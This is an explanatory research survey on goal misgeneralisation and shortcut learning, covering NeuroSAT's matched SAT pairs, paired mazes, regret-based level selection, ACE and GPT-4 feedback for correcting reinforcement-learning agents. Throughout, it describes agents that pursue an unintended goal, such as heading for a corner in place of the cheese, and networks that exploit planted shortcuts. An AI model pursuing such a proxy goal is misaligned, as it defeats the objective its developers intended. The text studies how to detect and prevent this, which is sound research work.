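NeuroSAT seems to have learned to search for solutions. Selsam and colleagues could read a correct solution from its internal values for 70% of the satisfiable problems, although its training labels indicated only whether a solution existed. They also gave it 4,888 satisfiable problems about graphs, such as colouring a graph's points so that no linked points match. It solved 85% of them, although it had not trained on any of these kinds of problem.

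*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared networks trained on seven SAT generators. Most did poorly on problems from generators they had not trained on, but those trained on NeuroSAT's pairs transferred better. The pairs may have helped by removing shortcuts, or just by being harder. On medium-sized problems, the best network scored 78% on the pairs and at least 85% on every other kind. NeuroSAT scored about 96% on both the small pairs and small random problems with three literals per clause, so comparing how well training on each transfers would help separate these explanations.

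Matching removes any clue that both members of a pair share, but the difference between them can contain a new shortcut. Selsam and colleagues made a second set of pairs by planting one of three small contradictions in each unsatisfiable problem. The satisfiable partner contained the same clauses with one literal negated. A network trained on these pairs reached 100% accuracy, apparently by memorising the three contradictions.

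Developers still use NeuroSAT's pairs. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) chose them because their design "prevents learning from superficial features". That claim is too strong, given the planted contradictions. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) uses only the unsatisfiable half of each pair, because its task is to predict which variables take part in a contradiction. The pairing gives no protection in that case, because the two problems no longer appear together with opposite answers.

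#### Pairs of mazes

The same idea could remove the shortcut in the imaginary environment from the audit section, where the first move could be predicted from the positions of the mouse and cheese. These two mazes have the same start and goal and differ only in the position of one wall.

```
+---+---+---+      +---+---+---+
| S         |      | S |       |
+---+---+   +      +   +---+   +
|         G |      |         G |
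+---+---+---+      +---+---+---+
```

The correct first move is right in one maze and down in the other. Both mazes have two dead ends and a three-move solution. If every maze in the training set had such a partner, a model that saw only the positions would choose the correct first move half the time. The later moves would need their own pairs, however, and a network could still learn to rely on the absence of loops.

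### Choosing levels by regret

If the generator makes a few levels that separate the regularity from the goal, a developer can train on those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this without telling the program which levels they are. The method uses regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the policy's return:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

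Suppose that 99% of levels have the cheese in the corner, and that reaching the cheese earns 1. A policy that always goes to the corner and stays there gets these results:

| Level | Share of levels | Best return | Policy's return | Policy's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In ordinary training, the corner policy averages 0.99 and a policy that seeks the cheese averages 1, so there is little pressure to change. In adversarial training, a second program, the adversary, chooses the levels to maximize regret. If it gives the rare levels a weight of $w$, the corner policy's regret is $w$, so the adversary sets $w=1$, and the difference in average return between the two policies becomes 1 instead of 0.01. If training makes the agent fetch the cheese in half of the rare levels, its regret there is still 0.5, and the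 adversary keeps choosing them.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work as well, because some levels are impossible. If walls block the way to the cheese, every policy gets zero return, so regret is also zero and a regret-maximising adversary does not choose the level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary that minimised return instead, around 80% of the levels it stored were impossible in most runs of the corner game. The agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

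#### What the theorem guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralisation. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels from $\Theta$.

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mix of levels. The guarantee is weaker if part of the level is hidden, because a single policy may not be able to do well in every level.

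Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mix of levels has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't cover levels outside $\Theta$, though, and it assumes that training succeeds in minimising regret.

#### How well it works in practice

The three games from the section on goals have 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two ways of choosing levels. Prioritised level replay generates new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls but not separate the cheese from the corner.

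In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best version of ACCEL worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But it relied on a program that solved each level to calculate the best possible return exactly, which developers often can't do in more complex games.

The other versions used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level as their estimate of the best possible return there. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it relied on this estimate. The separating levels have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance. This makes the estimate of the best return too low, so the adversary's estimate of regret is too low as well.

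Running ordinary training for longer was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the game with the dish, it eventually worked when 0.1% of levels were separating. With a smaller share, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. A regret-based run took about twice as long as an ordinary run with the same number of steps.

How the game presents its levels also matters. The researchers gave the agents the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to encourage dish-seeking. When the agents received each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few separating levels. A developer may therefore be able to weaken a regularity without changing the levels.

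Some agents still failed when the cheese was in certain positions. If the generator never made a separating level, the adversary had none to choose. In that case, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, so the editing program was acting as a second generator.

All these methods also need correct rewards in the separating levels. If a faulty checker rewards a wrong answer in some rare level, a policy that gives the right answer has high regret there, so the adversary would train the agent on the error.

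### Adding information after training

Two older methods try to correct an agent that has already learned the wrong goal. Both need levels where pursuing that goal leads to different behavior from pursuing the intended one, but neither needs to know the true rewards in those levels.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) began with a *CoinRun* agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. The agent then recorded images from the first 50 steps of 50 new levels with the coin elsewhere, and received no rewards. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the training data and proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the coin. The agent then trained in the new levels for 100,000 steps with that function as its reward.

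| Agent | Coin reached in new levels |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, using the average of both functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the person's choice | 71.7% |

The person's choice added about six percentage points. The ACE agents also had extra practice in the new levels, which might explain some of their gains over the standard agent. Without a score for an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, it is unclear how much further the agents could improve. ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard to check.

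Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to correct agents in the Procgen maze game. During training, the cheese was always within a region at the top right, whose size they varied. Two-thirds of the way through training, they recorded 158 runs of the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. GPT-4 compared pairs of these runs and picked the better run in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it as the reward for the rest of training, which took place in the original mazes.

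This improved the agent's score on mazes with the cheese anywhere for seven of the ten region sizes and made no difference for the other three. The comparison at each size seems to include only one trained agent of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

When the cheese was always in the corner, the feedback didn't help, because the agent went back to mazes where seeking the cheese and seeking the corner require the same moves. ACE avoids this problem because its agent keeps training in the new levels.

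A better judge would not change that. GPT-4 judged correctly 77% of the time whether a run had reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of mazes itself. Newer models are much better at mazes and would probably give more accurate feedback, but no later paper appears to have repeated either method in these games.

### Someone has to produce the exceptions

Adding generators doesn't help if they all share the regularity. Mazes generated by DFS, Kruskal's, Prim's and Wilson's algorithms all lack loops, so dead-end filling solves every one. Removing a few walls to create loops would do more to discourage that rule than adding a fifth algorithm for loop-free mazes.

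A developer should therefore choose generators by which rules they break, which requires identifying the rules first. Language models may help. In 80% of Nait El Barj and Sautory's queries, GPT-4's response included the possibility that the agent might be learning the cheese's location. But the responses also included other possible problems, which the researchers set aside, and someone still had to decide which ones to test.

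A remedy can also introduce a new regularity. For example, the generator that balanced the difficulty of graphs made the starting point the only one with no incoming link. The auditor should repeat the earlier checks on the new data, including testing whether a model can predict the answer when part of the input is hidden.

If no generator can produce the separating cases, the developer needs another approach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to earlier work on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for help, accepting a penalty for asking. They also mention describing the task to the agent in ordinary language, which might make it more likely to learn the intended goal. Neither approach requires generating the separating cases in advance, but the first depends on the agent recognising when a situation is unfamiliar.
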